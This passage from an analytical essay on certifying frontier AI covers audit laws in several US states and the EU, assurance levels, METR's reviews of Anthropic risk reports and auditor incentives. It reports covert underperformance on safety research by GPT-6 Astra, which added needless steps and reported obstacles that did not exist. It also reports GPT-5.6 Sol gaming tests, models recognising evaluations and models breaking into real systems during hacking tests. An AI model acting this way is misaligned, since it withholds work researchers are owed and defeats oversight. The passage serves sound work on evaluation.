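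The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. The order moved the register's launch from January 2029 to 1 December 2027, but registration becomes compulsory only on 1 January 2029, for anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit in California. This would probably include an audit of whether a developer follows the safety framework that state law makes it publish, but not a pre-release test of a model's hacking skills if no state law requires the test. Much of what evaluators do today could therefore continue without registration.

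To register, an auditor sends the agency its business details, any certifications and a description of its procedures, and pays a fee. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) contains no entrance test, and the agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. Anyone can report misconduct by a registered auditor, and the agency can investigate and remove offenders after giving them a chance to correct the problem. Relying mainly on complaints costs little to run and keeps the market open to newcomers, but an incompetent auditor can do business until someone notices. The people best placed to notice are the auditor's clients and its own employees, whom AB 1405 protects if they report their firm.

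AB 1405's rules on independence are more detailed than SB 813's. Auditors may not have a financial, business or employment interest that would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they may not audit their own work. A firm cannot assign anyone who had material responsibility for the subject of the audit while working for the client in the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors going to work for clients is weaker. Earlier versions would have barred them from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, but the final law only stops individuals from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they could start discussing a job as soon as it ends.

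The report goes to the client, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it. It must include the results, the evidence for them, and any gaps in the auditor's access. It must also cover whether the company has followed its own internal safety standards, as far as these fall within the audit's scope. This is the closest either California law comes to certification, though the company may have written the requirement it is checked against. The signed statement at the end confirms only that the audit followed AB 1405.

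AB 1405 treats licensed accountants separately. If they follow their profession's existing rules, they count as meeting AB 1405's requirements on independence and reporting. The state accountancy board investigates complaints against them, so two auditors doing the same job could answer to different authorities. This approach seems consistent with Brown's argument that AI assurance should build on the accounting profession.

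### What an audit is worth in court

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises an earlier version under which the attorney general would have designated private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to certify AI models and applications as safe. These organisations could also have withdrawn their certificates. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care, meaning the court would have assumed the developer had been careful unless the person suing showed otherwise.

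The presumption would have given developers a strong reason to accept outside scrutiny voluntarily. But it would have made a private body's certificate an obstacle for people the model had harmed. The breast implant maker PIP had a certifier's approval throughout its fraud, and under a similar rule its victims would have had to argue against that approval in court. A presumption also makes sense only if certifiers know what a safe model looks like, and the UK's AI Security Institute had thought the science too immature for that. Later versions of the bill dropped both the certificates and the presumption.

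Under the enacted law, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit took place under a standard identified through SB 813 is instead "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law firm's analysis, calls the provision's exact meaning unclear and suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

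The clause could help either side in a lawsuit because it covers the fact that an audit happened, whatever the result and whether or not the auditor was an IVO. A developer could cite an audit to show that it had taken care, while a plaintiff could cite the same audit to show that the developer knew about a weakness and released the model anyway. A cautious company lawyer might respond by keeping audits narrow or not commissioning any, contrary to what the legislature wanted.

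Connecticut went further in its pilot, part of a broad bill (HB 5222) that passed in May 2026. The state's Department of Consumer Protection can approve up to five IVOs to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and according to Kalkar and colleagues, companies that pass can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. Of the enacted US laws, this one comes closest to official certification, because the state approves the evaluator, sets the standards and attaches a benefit to passing. The pilot applies to AI systems in use, such as a company's hiring tool, so it is of limited help in deciding whether a developer should release a new frontier model.

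The benefit gives the Connecticut pilot some of the strengths and weaknesses of California's abandoned presumption. State-set standards make it harder for a company to pass by choosing an easy test, and a limit of five IVOs lets officials watch each one closely. But if a certified system harms people, a court will have to decide how much weight to give an early, experimental certificate.

### Illinois requires audits without choosing auditors

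Illinois became the first US state to mandate independent audits of frontier developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the annual audits start a year later, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Earlier laws in California and New York mostly required developers to assess their own risks and disclose the results. Supporters had wanted those laws to require independent audits too, but neither final law included the requirement, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, describes the Illinois audits as part of a broader shift from disclosure to verification.

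Illinois law requires auditors to be "competent" and "financially independent" of the frontier companies. However, Kalkar and colleagues found no body in the law with the power to designate auditors, so a developer will probably be the first to judge whether its own auditor meets these requirements. The attorney general might later disagree, but probably has few staff who can tell a good evaluation of an AI model from a poor one. Only that office can enforce the law, and members of the public cannot sue under it.

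California's criteria are due eight months before the first Illinois audits can begin. A developer that hired a California-designated IVO for an Illinois audit would have some evidence of the auditor's competence, though Illinois would not have to accept it. Developers in California don't have to use a designated IVO, and one of the main practical effects of the designation could be to lend credibility to auditors in other states.

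An annual audit also cannot check every model before release. Kalkar and colleagues cite an average pace of one model every two months, at which a leading developer would release about six models between audits. The audit can still examine what lasts longer than a model, such as whether the company follows its safety framework.

Legislators and critics disagree about how legal requirements affect the quality of evaluations. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California Assembly member who wrote AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that companies may test models only to reassure the public, and that strong legal requirements can prevent this. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, argued that organisations tend to do the minimum when they assess something only because the law requires it. Evaluators may then struggle to get the cooperation needed for deeper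 changes.

Both effects are plausible. A company that already welcomes scrutiny might become more guarded once the results can reach an attorney general, while one that refuses all scrutiny would at least have to let someone in. The second effect seems more important to me than it does to critics of mandates, because voluntary evaluation leaves out the developers that most need it.

 

So far, Virginia has only ordered a study of independent verification organizations (IVOs). HB 797, enacted in April 2026, has the state's Technology and Science Commission examine whether they would be feasible and useful there.

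### California's November recommendations

In his executive order, Newsom also asked for expert advice on stronger laws by 16 November 2026, and his office released it two days later. The advisers were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, and three academics: Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. According to the Governor of California's press release, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommend that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment.

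CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that the state would also license IVOs and could revoke the licences of those that lost their independence or technical expertise. The advisers want California to consider having officials assign evaluators to companies, and to give the state an emergency power to shut models down.

In his executive order, Newsom had asked about independent checks of developers' safety frameworks and risk assessments under standards that an IVO had judged adequate. An IVO would then have had a say in both the standards and the verdict on whether developers met them. Under the November recommendations, the state would set at least the baseline standards, which would keep those two roles further apart.

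None of this is law. Legislators could introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has pledged to move quickly after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

### Federal and Ohio proposals

Two proposals in Congress would officially recognize evaluators and require developers to be evaluated. The bipartisan FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would have IVOs assess very large frontier developers every six months to verify that they are reducing catastrophic risks. The Department of Commerce would license the IVOs, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) would develop evaluation frameworks and standards. In September, Ted Lieu, a Democrat who co-chairs the House AI caucus, called for a committee vote on the bill. In October, Kalkar and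 colleagues still listed the bill's status as introduced. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act is still a discussion draft, from June 2026. Under it, CAISI would license the IVOs, which would audit frontier models twice a year. The draft would override some state laws on AI governance, so it could affect what Illinois and California have just set up.

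The draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. Small evaluators might welcome this, since a single claim over a catastrophe could bankrupt them, and a developer could otherwise threaten to sue over an unfavourable report. But the protection would also cover carelessness. The Paris court that ruled against TÜV Rheinland over the PIP implants found it negligent, which falls short of wilful misconduct. An IVO that made the same kind of mistake could escape liability under the draft, leaving the threat of losing its licence as its main incentive to be careful.

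Ohio's HB 628, introduced in December 2025, is voluntary, like California's law. The state attorney general would license IVOs that are independent of the AI industry and have rigorous enough methods for the risks they choose to assess. The attorney general could revoke a licence if the methods became obsolete, which is sensible because a test may be too easy for models released a year later. This bill, too, will lapse if it does not pass before the legislature's term ends on 31 December.

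Kalkar and colleagues object that most of these measures focus on frontier companies and catastrophic risks. A hospital or employer that buys an AI product needs to know how the product will behave where it is used, which a twice-yearly audit of the model's developer will not show. The objection is fair, though legislators also have reasons to start with the few companies whose mistakes could do the most damage. Connecticut's pilot is the main exception to this focus, and might show whether IVOs can serve ordinary buyers.

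### Europe's two separate systems

For frontier models, the EU relies on its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025). Signing is voluntary, but the AI Act binds companies either way, and signatories can use the Code to show that they comply. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves.

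A signatory can skip the outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when its model is at least as safe, for the risk in question, as a model that already counts as a safe reference. The second is when it looked for qualified evaluators early enough but failed to appoint any. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of such a search. A signatory that fails to appoint an evaluator must take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

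The Code describes what makes an evaluator qualified, including expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and adequate information security. No EU body designates evaluators for this purpose, so the developer decides who qualifies. The developer also initially judges whether an exception applies. With so few evaluators available, some exception for scarcity is hard to avoid, but a company could offer terms that no evaluator would accept and then proceed without one. The Commission's AI Office can question the company's reasons and has its own powers to evaluate models, but it does not issue safety certificates.

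The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems do provide for certificates, issued by notified bodies, the outside assessors the EU also uses for breast implants. These bodies will assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. For most other high-risk uses, including hiring, the provider checks its own system and declares that it conforms, so a biased hiring tool could reach the market without an outside check.

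An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has delayed these duties. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, a notified body's certificate will cover a particular system for a particular purpose, not the general-purpose model inside it.

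### Public institutes test models but do not certify them

The UK's AI Security Institute has some of the strongest technical staff of any public evaluator, and developers give it access to models before release. In *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), published under its former name, it said that it was not a regulator, that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that developers remained responsible for deciding whether to release their systems.

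CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, has a similar role in the United States. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and works on standards. No current statute provides the power to license evaluators, but the federal proposals would give that power to CAISI or its parent department.

A public institute has good reason to stay out of certification, because it depends largely on developers' cooperation for access, and developers might cooperate less if each test could end in an official failure. But even if the institute certifies nothing, a developer can truthfully announce that a government institute tested its model, and many people will take that to mean the government approved it.

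### Two voluntary pledges from the autumn

The White House accord of September 2026 has no such official evaluator, and it gives the companies' auditors no official status. A signatory that broke its promise of independent audits would face embarrassment and political pressure, but no legal penalty. Under the timetable that Stan reported, the companies are to hire their auditors before they have control standards. An auditor could therefore accept the job before knowing what it will have to check, and a company could choose its auditor before anyone can judge whether that auditor is competent to apply the standards.

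The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is broader and vaguer. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that its signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. Each signatory can therefore decide for itself when testing is appropriate. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft signed, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. O'Shaughnessy told Jefferson Public Radio in October that an international framework for evaluating commercial AI would be very hard to create until the United States had its own.

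## What can a certificate truthfully say about an AI system?

The auditors hired under the White House accord will have to put their findings in writing. No evaluator can support a one-line verdict that a model is safe or unsafe, though many readers will look for one. A model's safety depends on who uses it, with which tools and behind which filters, and nobody can test every combination. Evaluators can truthfully make only much narrower claims, and those claims are of little use unless somebody else could check them and find them wrong.

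### What a checkable statement contains

In the hypothetical case of the 20% limit, where the model solved 9 attack tasks out of 50, a careful evaluator might write this:

> Between 2 and 6 November, we gave build 4.1.2 of the model 50 attack tasks, with one attempt at each. The cyber filters were off, and the model had the developer's standard tools. It solved 9 tasks (18%; 95% interval 10% to 31%). The developer's rule requires evidence that the true rate is below 20%, and these results do not provide it. The developer did not show us its own results on similar tasks. This statement lapses on 6 February, or earlier if the developer retrains the model or gives it new tools.

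The certificate includes the build number because a product can change while keeping its name. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to the model, the software around it or the way people use it can make an accurate finding misleading within days or weeks. They want every finding to state its assumptions and to lapse automatically when one of them stops being true. Outsiders may not know when a developer has retrained a model, so this works only if the developer has to tell the evaluator. The fixed date is a crude safeguard in case the developer doesn't.

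A new kind of use should count as a change too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes giving limited internal access to a model trained for very long tasks. Staff saw failures that the pre-release evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new evaluations and added monitoring, then restored some access. Anyone who had certified the model on the old tests would have had to withdraw the certificate, even if every score in it was accurate.

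The statement also has to name the requirement, which is easy when it is a 20% limit and harder when it is a word like "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) spends about three pages on definitions before arguing that the company's models pose a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment, meaning behaviour their developer did not intend.

A certificate can easily omit evidence that the evaluator did not see or may not publish. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers four companies, addresses unpublished evidence before its findings. It opens with the assessment dates, 16 February to 16 March, and a statement about the passages that companies had redacted from the public version. According to the statement, none of the redacted information was important to METR's conclusions unless the report notes otherwise. Readers therefore know whether the conclusions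 depend on material they can't see.

### The evaluation boundary and "insufficient evidence"

The evaluation boundary separates what an evaluator examined from what it did not. In the invented statement, the boundary includes one build, 50 tasks and one set of tools, but excludes the filters, the customers and everything the developer's own staff do with the model. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating part of a system as enough to judge the whole.

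Readers may get the wrong idea even if every sentence an evaluator writes is true. A developer might advertise that outsiders tested its model for biological misuse when they tested only one filter, in English, for four days. A certificate should therefore state the scope of the test in its first lines, where a press office will find it harder to leave out.

An evaluator can finish its tests and still have no reliable result to report. This happened to METR with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR gave the model more than 100 coding tasks to estimate its time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes half the time. The model broke rules or exploited loopholes more than any public model METR had evaluated. Its estimated time horizon was about 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as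 failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. Excluding them removed some of the most informative tasks and made the estimate too uncertain to use. METR published the numbers but did not consider any of them a robust measurement.

If METR had been allowed only "pass" and "fail", it would have had to choose how to count cheating, and that choice could have determined the verdict. This is another reason to allow "insufficient evidence" as a result, as Kalkar and colleagues propose. A model that fails a capability test has shown a worrying ability, whereas an inconclusive test doesn't settle whether the model has that ability, so a better test is needed.

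The evaluator should also give the reason. If the test was too small, more tasks may settle the question. If the model's behaviour spoiled the test, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, more of the same tasks probably won't. If the developer withheld something the evaluator needed, readers should know that the developer chose to leave that gap.

### Four assurance levels

Two auditors can make the same statement based on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how much confidence an audit can support.

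AAL-1 is an audit of particular systems over a limited period. The auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about how those systems behave. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the peak of existing practice and recommended it as a starting point for frontier AI in general.

For AAL-2, the auditor gets more non-public information, relies less on the company's own claims and looks at risks across the whole company. As well as testing the model, the auditor might read the records of a release decision and interview the people who argued against it. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced developers to reach this level in the near term.

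At AAL-3, the auditor would assume still less and would examine the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks. The result should support strong conclusions about the company as a whole, but the company could still have deceived the auditor.

AAL-4 would close that gap by verifying continuously, so the auditor could rule out any deception large enough to matter. The auditor would need to know, for example, that the model running on the company's servers is the one it tested and that nobody has edited the logs.

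Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. If so, no one certifying an AI company today can rule out that the company lied to them. A truthful certificate would separate the facts the auditor verified from those it accepted on the company's word.

### Access levels under the EU Code

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) grades the access a developer gives an outside evaluator, rather than how much confidence the result deserves. It starts from the EU Code of Practice, which calls for "appropriate" access without specifying what that involves. The Code mentions three standards that could count as appropriate, and the paper matches an access level to each.

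| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send queries and read the outputs | Minimal | Minor updates and low-risk models | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Limited access to internals, such as log-probabilities | Substantial | Significant jumps in capability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | Full access to internals, and the ability to train the model further | Comprehensive | Step changes in capability, or releases that depend on the result | "More innovative" processes |

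Log-probabilities show how much probability the model assigned to each possible next piece of text. With them, an evaluator can see when a model nearly gave the right answer, while the output alone would show only a miss. This allows a more precise estimate from the same tasks. With AL3, an evaluator can also train the model on the kind of task being tested, which may bring out abilities that no prompt would.

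The scheme covers time separately, from no access before release to more than 20 business days. The UK's AI Security Institute and another evaluator, Apollo Research, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. That may be enough to run existing tests, but it leaves little time to design new ones or find out why a task broke.

More access helps most with false negatives, where a test misses a dangerous ability. It also creates security risks. Outsiders can use log-probabilities to work out details of a model's size and design, and a malicious evaluator could misuse a version that never refuses. Charnock and colleagues think developers can probably manage these risks with measures from other industries, such as temporary accounts and on-site reading rooms.

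The match with the Code is the paper's own interpretation. If it is correct, a developer could offer the least access in the table and truthfully call it best practice.

The access levels do not correspond directly to assurance levels. An evaluator with AL3 access for a month might know a model's capabilities well but not know whether anyone at the company reads the alarms from its monitoring system. An auditor working toward AAL-2 would have to find that out, and might need only modest access to the model to do so. A certificate should give both levels, because a reader who sees only "full access to the model" could easily mistake it for full access to the company.

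### Agreeing with a conclusion without certifying the argument

A reviewer may believe a report's conclusion and still refuse to certify it because too much of the evidence is missing. METR has been in a similar position with Anthropic's risk reports, which argue that the company's models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. In the first review, METR (2025) read redacted and unredacted drafts of a pilot report and obtained further evidence that was not public. Anthropic's report and METR's review both went through several revisions as a result.

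In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. Its main disagreement was about the alignment assessment, Anthropic's tests for misaligned behaviour. The model might have recognised that it was being tested, and METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that the tests had missed. METR also wrote that it was more confident because the public had already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. It later reviewed Anthropic's revised report too, but recommended that readers rely on its review of the original.

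METR's next review, in May, was harsher. Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. Part of its evidence was a survey about how its staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". Its argument did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up AI research substantially before fully automating it.

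In its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. On that evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the claim. It agreed because its own evaluations since the release of Opus 4.6 indicated that the model could not do the research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any of them. METR took into account the changes Anthropic proposed to the section, but still found the support inadequate.

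If asked for a certificate that month, METR could truthfully have stated that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but not that Anthropic's report showed this. The difference matters for the next model because Anthropic might well reuse the report's argument, but the later evidence that persuaded METR was about Opus 4.6.

In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to the Japanese news article *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」* (ITmedia). Anthropic's new risk report covered its models as of 15 July, including one used only internally. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes assessed the claim for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). They worked only from the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. It may not meet even AAL-1 by the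 standards of Brundage and colleagues.

Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited capabilities rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples in the internal version that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

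Agreement on these grounds does not last long, because the argument that a model can't do much damage gets weaker with each more capable model. Evidence that the company's monitoring works would hold up better. The review appeared 97 days after the date the report covered, and Anthropic had released newer models by then. A certificate reading only "low risk" would not have shown that those models needed a new argument.

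After the October review, METR made minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments but kept all its conclusions. It expected different terms in future because Anthropic had announced deeper access for independent evaluators. METR's November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on a private version of the report and extensive other non-public data, which is closer to AAL-2, at least on this subject. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but it thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

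These answer two different questions, and a certificate would have to specify which one it covers. The second is hard to answer precisely. Alongside the review, METR published a study estimating how fast Anthropic's models were improving. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi, a blogger who follows AI closely, gives the main estimate as about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. With a range that wide, METR may not have been able to defend a stronger claim than "plausible". Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. Outsiders cannot fully check either view, because the public version omits some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk.

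Within days, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 without treating the threshold as crossed. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi objected that METR's estimate made confidence on this point unjustified. But the estimate referred to a different internal model. METR had tested only an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2, and that version was stronger at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Thezvi considers the models reasonably close in capability, which would make the estimate relevant. That may be right, but it is an inference about a model the estimate did not cover, and METR could not make it on Anthropic's behalf in its review.

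### When a model recognises the test

METR's worry about Opus 4.6 applies to any certificate based on a model's behaviour. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, its score may describe only how it behaves in tests. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's August report acknowledges that its ways of measuring this awareness are imperfect, so models may recognise tests more often than researchers can detect. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi notes that OpenAI reported more signs of this awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

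OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study in which models especially prone to "metagaming", or reasoning about the test itself, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. An evaluator therefore can't correct a score by assuming that models always behave a bit worse in real use than when they know they are being tested.

However, the models that scored better in OpenAI's tests also tended to do better in real use. This suggests that comparisons may be easier to defend than absolute rates. An evaluator might be justified in certifying that one model ignored fewer warnings than another in the same test, but not that it ignores 2% of warnings in general. Even comparisons become doubtful when the models differ greatly in ability, because a test environment that looked realistic to one generation may be obviously artificial to the next.

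### When AI systems run and grade the tests

AI systems increasingly conduct evaluations as well as undergo them. OpenAI uses AI agents to try to provoke misbehaviour in its models. Anthropic's August report includes Claude's review of the misalignment assessment, even though Claude is the system being assessed.

Human evaluators often cannot realistically read all the evidence. After Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests, Anthropic had an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts, the records of what models did in each test. The search found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company found this set, which contained a fourth incident, only while gathering files for METR.

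Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The result is useful evidence, but Claude was looking for misbehaviour by Claude models and may overlook the same things they do.

Errors by an AI grader can also change a verdict. Suppose an AI system grades the 50 attack tasks and overlooks one real success in four, but never counts a failure as a success. A recorded rate of 18% would then correspond to

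$$\frac{0.18}{0.75} = 0.24$$

or 24%, which is over the limit. More tasks would narrow the interval around 18%, but it would be the wrong number. A second grader helps only if it makes different mistakes. If two graders each miss 10% of successes independently, both will miss only 1%. If they miss the same ones, the second grader adds nothing.

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence of a fault that could affect both models being tested and models that help with testing. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* began after OpenAI researchers complained that GPT-6 Astra was adding unnecessary steps to safety work, abandoning working solutions and reporting obstacles that did not exist. One evaluation of sabotage by models stalled for days, then progressed quickly once the researcher switched to another model.

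OpenAI measured the effect with pairs of coding tasks, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report. The code in each pair was technically identical, but the names, comments and documentation made one version look like safety research and the other like capabilities research. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking list in the safety version, compared with 16% in the capabilities version. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

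Open refusals explained little of the difference. When OpenAI excluded them, the gap was still 5 percentage points. It was 4.7 points after OpenAI also removed cases where the model's written reasoning revealed a decision to withhold help, and fell to 0.75 points only after it removed every case where the reasoning contained even brief ethical doubt. This links the gap to the model's doubts but does not prove they caused it, since the doubts may have been more common on tasks that differed in other ways.

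The problem also appeared in everyday work. In 0.25% of employees' requests on safety and alignment, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user, compared with 0.11% of requests on capabilities. OpenAI thinks the first figure may be a lower bound, as quoted by thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Its monitors did not flag most of the sessions in which researchers had noticed the problem. In a passage quoted by Transformer, OpenAI had acknowledged at the model's launch that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

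OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was strategically trying to obstruct safety research, and considers excessive caution the most likely explanation. The missing work matters more for a certificate than the motive does, because an evaluator who used such a model to write attack tasks could end up with a weaker test than planned, which would make the next model look safer.

The study also found that the gap between safety and capabilities tasks grew from almost nothing to 6 points during Astra's training. In some tests, one of the automated graders from that training rated covert underperformance more favourably than an open refusal or a complete job. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the behaviour. But if a developer used the same grader in an evaluation meant to detect covert underperformance, it might reward it instead.

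A certificate should name any AI system that wrote, ran or graded the tests, and its developer. The evaluator could also have people and another developer's model redo a sample of the work, and publish how often the results differed.

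## Who chooses, pays and edits the evaluator?

An evaluator that knows how to write an accurate certificate may still have reasons not to. The developer often picks the evaluator, sometimes pays it, and usually reads the report before anyone else. Some invented figures illustrate how strong the resulting pressure can be.

### What an honest report can cost

Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $2 million a year, and the contract has three years left. The evaluator then finds a serious weakness. If reporting it plainly would raise the chance of losing the remaining contract by 40 percentage points, doing so would cost the evaluator $2.4 million on average (0.4 × $6 million).

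The evaluator could instead shade the report, for example by moving the weakness to an appendix and calling it an area for improvement. The threat of a penalty deters this only if

$$\text{penalty} > \frac{2.4 \text{ million}}{\text{chance of being caught}}$$

If checks catch shading 10% of the time, the penalty has to exceed $24 million to deter it, compared with $4.8 million if they catch it 50% of the time. A small nonprofit probably couldn't pay $24 million, so checking its work more often would be a better deterrent than threatening the larger penalty.

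If someone other than the developer assigns the evaluator, and keeps giving it work whatever it finds, the 40 points fall to zero because the evaluator no longer loses work by reporting candidly. Even a small penalty is then enough to deter misleading reports.

The calculation is crude because it counts all the lost revenue as a loss, though the evaluator's staff could do other work, and doesn't account for the many people who would report honestly even if it hurt them. It also leaves out the risk of losing access. A developer can refuse to let even an unpaid evaluator test its models again, and a group that studies frontier models can do little without access to them.

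### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best test of these incentives comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants with a high potential to pollute had to send the regulator a yearly environmental audit by an auditor they chose and paid. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the regulator to change this arrangement for a randomly chosen half of 473 plants.

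For two years, these plants got a randomly assigned auditor, paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked the auditors by repeating their readings at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust in chimney smoke, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where a false reading is most useful to a plant. Auditors in the reformed half were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were also more truthful at the reformed plants, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

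Plants under the reform also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the biggest cuts at the plants that had been furthest over the limits. They had good reason to cut pollution, because the regulator could punish a plant once it knew how much the plant really emitted. Few laws yet attach a comparable consequence to a bad finding about an AI model.

The researchers tested the changes together, so the main result doesn't show how well random assignment would have worked alone. In terms of the invented calculation, random assignment and central payment reduced the loss from reporting honestly, while the back-checks raised the chance that dishonest reporting would be caught.

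The back-checks worked because a second team could measure the same chimney. For AI, a second evaluator could rerun some of the tests on the same build of a model. This would work for a score, but it would be harder for a judgement such as "the company's monitoring is adequate". Random assignment also needs many auditors who can do the same job. AI evaluators are scarce, and some specialise in biology and others in hacking, so there might be only two or three to choose from.

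### Credit ratings, Enron's auditor and the PCAOB

Bond ratings provide evidence on the effect of payment by itself. In the early 1970s, the rating agency Moody's charged the companies that issued bonds, while its rival S&P still charged investors. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower until it began charging issuers in 1974, then rose to match Moody's. The increase was concentrated in bonds that were expected to bring higher fees or had weaker credit, where S&P had the most to gain by pleasing the issuer.

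Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies rated mortgage securities under the same system. A few banks put these securities together and could take their business to whichever agency was most generous. The official US inquiry into the crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities given Moody's top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. Payment was only part of the cause. The agencies' models also underestimated a nationwide fall in house prices, and an agency working for investors could have made the same mistake.

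Like the market for bond ratings, AI evaluation has a few large repeat customers and a product that outsiders struggle to check. But banks needed a rating from somebody, because many investors could hold only highly rated bonds, whereas in most places an AI developer that dislikes every available evaluator can go without one.

An auditor that also sells other services to its client has more income to lose if it upsets that client. In 2000, the American energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for audits and $27 million for consulting and other work. Enron collapsed in 2001 after years of accounting fraud. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that Andersen ignored signs of fraud because it did not want to upset a valuable client.

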